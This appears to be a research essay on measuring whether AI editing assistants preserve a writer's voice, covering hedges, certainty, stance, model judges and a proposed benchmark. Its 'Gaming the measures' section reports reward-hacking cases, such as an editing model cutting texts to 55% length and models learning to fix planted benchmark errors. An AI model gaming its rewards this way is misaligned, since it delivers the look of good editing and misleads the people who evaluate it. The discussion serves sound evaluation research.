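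A more reliable method is to list what matters in a document and check each item. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* does this for 52 kinds of document. For a recipe, its program extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't. General similarity measures, including a model acting as judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these tailored scores. For the library letter, the list would include the parent's claims, how sure they are of each, and what they want the council to do.

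### Hedges and position

Hedge retention is the share of a draft's hedges that survive an edit. A hedge survives only if it still qualifies the same claim. Suppose a draft letter hedges the claim that a saving is small, and an assistant's edit reads, "The saving is small, and they're probably going to lose more than that in goodwill." The letter still contains "probably", but the claim about the saving has lost its hedge. Liao and colleagues point to BioScope, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the hedges and the words each one covers.

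Totals can hide most of the changes. In the medical notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, the number of reworded sections with a hedge rose by only 1,668, because thousands of gains and losses partly cancelled each other out.

A writer can also change how certain a sentence sounds without adding or removing a hedge, for example by replacing "suggest" with "show". Belem and colleagues therefore define certainty distortion as the share of edits for which

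*δ* = *c*(edit) − *c*(draft)

isn't zero, where *c* is how certain a text sounds. They couldn't measure *c* reliably for one text at a time, so their model judge compared each pair of versions twice, in both orders and without knowing which was the original. The researchers counted contradictory answers as a tie.

Researchers can test whether an edit changes the author's position by asking readers to rate how far a text supports or opposes a proposal, from 0 to 100. Each reader should see only one version, so that nobody is looking for a difference. The shift is the edit's average rating minus the draft's. Researchers should report the average size of the shifts as well as their average direction, because softening a supporter's text and softening an opponent's text move the ratings in opposite directions, which would otherwise cancel out.

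Ratings from a few readers can't reliably show whether an edit changed the position expressed in a single letter. If readers' ratings of a text have a standard deviation of 20 points and ten readers rate each version, the difference between the two average ratings has a standard error of 20 × √(2/10), or about 9 points. That is too large to detect an edit that softened the parent's position by 5 points. Averaging over 200 letters reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points.

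Model judges are cheaper, but they can miss a changed claim when the text around it has been polished. Kaliutau took 80 passages and strengthened one claim in each, for instance by changing "often" to "always". Four models judged whether each altered passage kept the original meaning, then judged a version with the same altered sentence but everything around it rewritten. The models should have rejected both versions, but all four approved the second more often than the first, by 23 to 60 percentage points.

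In one case, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rejected a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". It approved the rewritten version and described the change as minor.

Giving judges a short checklist that covered negation, frequency and certainty, among other things, cut wrongful approvals by 24 to 76 points. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, still approved 19 of the 80 altered passages. The checklist may also make judges too strict. With it, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected about a tenth of the passages whose only change was an added heading.

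### The author's own verdict

Only the author knows whether they would stand by a sentence. But authors miss changes, and they are often content with edited texts that have lost much of their style by researchers' measures, so it matters when researchers ask them. Before seeing any edit, the author could mark phrases they want to keep, state their position in a sentence, and say how sure they are of each claim. After seeing the edit, they could judge each change separately.

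Researchers shouldn't count a change as damage if the author has seen and approved it, whatever the style measures show. They should record general satisfaction with the finished letter separately.

### A test for editing assistants

Existing benchmarks test only parts of voice preservation. NC-Bench's *Preservation* leaderboard ranks 89 models on preservation in text editing, and 28 of them score above 98%. The leaderboard doesn't specify what the models had to preserve, and scores this high do little to distinguish the best models. *HyperEdit* (2025) describes several collections of editing tasks, including InstrEditBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, and Beemo, which contains people's edits of machine-written text. A test of voice preservation would instead need machine edits of people's writing and a record of what each writer wanted to keep.

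Such a test could start with 200 people who each write a letter, story or opinion piece and correct any mistakes they notice. The researchers would then plant a few clear errors, such as "their" for "they're", so that they know the fewest changes needed to fix each draft. Each writer would mark the protected features as described above and supply two other texts for measuring style. Some drafts should contain things that only look like errors, such as dialect grammar or deliberate repetition. Others should include a doubtful factual claim, so that an assistant can earn credit for asking about it.

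Testers would ask each assistant to proofread, tighten, improve and rewrite every draft, and to draft a new version from notes. The specification in the previous section determines which changes count as damage under each request. Each assistant should edit every draft several times, because an assistant's output varies.

Three professional editors would carry out the same requests, to provide the human baseline that van Nuenen's experiment lacked. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues used human edits as a baseline in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). They had models improve 200 passages, taken from computer science abstracts, that people had already edited. Even when told whether to change a word, a phrase or a whole sentence, the models made sentence-level changes more often than people had.

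Human edits aren't a perfect standard, though. In the same study, people's revisions did little to improve the overall quality of the abstracts and tended to weaken the parts that were already strong. The human baseline is therefore more useful for judging how much an assistant should change than for judging the quality of its changes.

Finally, readers who don't know how each version was produced would rate its position, confidence and clarity. A friend of each writer could also compare two edits and choose the one that sounds more like the writer. Most of the experiments on voice have not included readers who know the writer.

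### Scoring the library letter

The draft letter has one error, two contractions ("don't" twice), three first-person words ("I" twice and "My") and two hedges ("as far as I can tell" and "probably"). It takes one position, opposition to the closure, and "I don't think" counts as part of that position. The table shows how the two edits, an untouched draft and a reversed letter score as responses to a request to proofread. The reversed letter corrects "their" but deletes the first "don't".

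| | Untouched draft | Corrected letter | Polished letter | Reversed letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors removed | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Contractions kept | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| First-person words kept | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Hedges kept | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Position kept | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All protected features kept | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
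| Normalized edit distance | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Excess distance | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Joint result | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The reversed letter keeps three-quarters of the protected features and barely changes the wording, but it has the parent asking the council to close the library. Averaging the scores would rank it far above the polished letter, though the parent would probably be much angrier about it. This is why the test uses a joint result, which an edit can fail by changing a single position.

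Some of these entries depend on judgement, such as whether the polished letter still counts as opposing the closure. Simple counts can also be misleading. The corrected letter now has three contractions, because "they're" counts as one, so a program that compared totals would report that the parent's style had become more informal.

### Gaming the measures

Developers who train a model to score well on a measure may get behaviour they didn't intend. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editing model trained by rewards. Without a penalty for losing meaning, it cut texts to 55% of their original length. A model rewarded for contractions could use them throughout a formal letter, and one rewarded for keeping hedges could attach them to the wrong claims.

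Rewards can also train a model to edit with restraint. Zhu and colleagues gave a model 0.1 points minus the excess distance for a repair that worked, and −0.2 points for one that failed, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. On types of bug that weren't in its training, 78.2% of the model's repairs worked, with an average excess of 0.050. When the reward depended only on success, 73.5% of repairs worked, with an average excess of 0.189.

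The model did much worse when trained to copy the smallest repairs directly, fixing 93.2% of familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of unfamiliar ones. An assistant could similarly learn to fix the errors planted in a benchmark without learning to edit lightly, so researchers should keep some drafts secret and regularly plant new kinds of error.

### When judges disagree

People agree much less about how certain a text sounds than about how faithful a code repair is. In the study by Belem and colleagues, agreement on which text sounded more certain was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers who judged which code repair was more faithful reached 0.85 on a similar scale. People probably disagree about certainty partly because "likely" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone.

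Adding readers makes the average rating more stable but doesn't resolve disagreement among them. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of ratings as well as the average. They should also include some pairs with an obvious difference and some with none, to catch careless readers. If readers split evenly over whether an edit weakened a claim, the author should decide.

### Privacy and dialect

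Testing voice preservation requires samples of people's writing, and the writing habits that make a sample useful can also identify its author. Removing names isn't enough, because the program that Baumler and colleagues used could often match two texts by the same person even though the personal details were invented. Researchers could calculate style scores on the writer's own computer and collect only the scores. Using published authors' work instead would avoid the privacy problem, but models may already have been trained on it.

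A test can also be unfair if its designers treat one dialect as correct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examined how six models preferred to continue the line "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", although the second matches the dialect of the first line. This measured how models continue a text, but an assistant with the same preference could easily "correct" the dialect in a draft. A test would reward that change if the human correctors who supplied its reference answers had made it too.

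Speakers of each dialect should check which forms count as errors, and researchers should report results for each dialect separately. Suppose an assistant preserves the voice in 95% of 900 letters in standard English but in only 45% of 100 letters in dialect. Its overall score would be 90%, even though it failed to preserve the voice in 55 of the 100 dialect letters.
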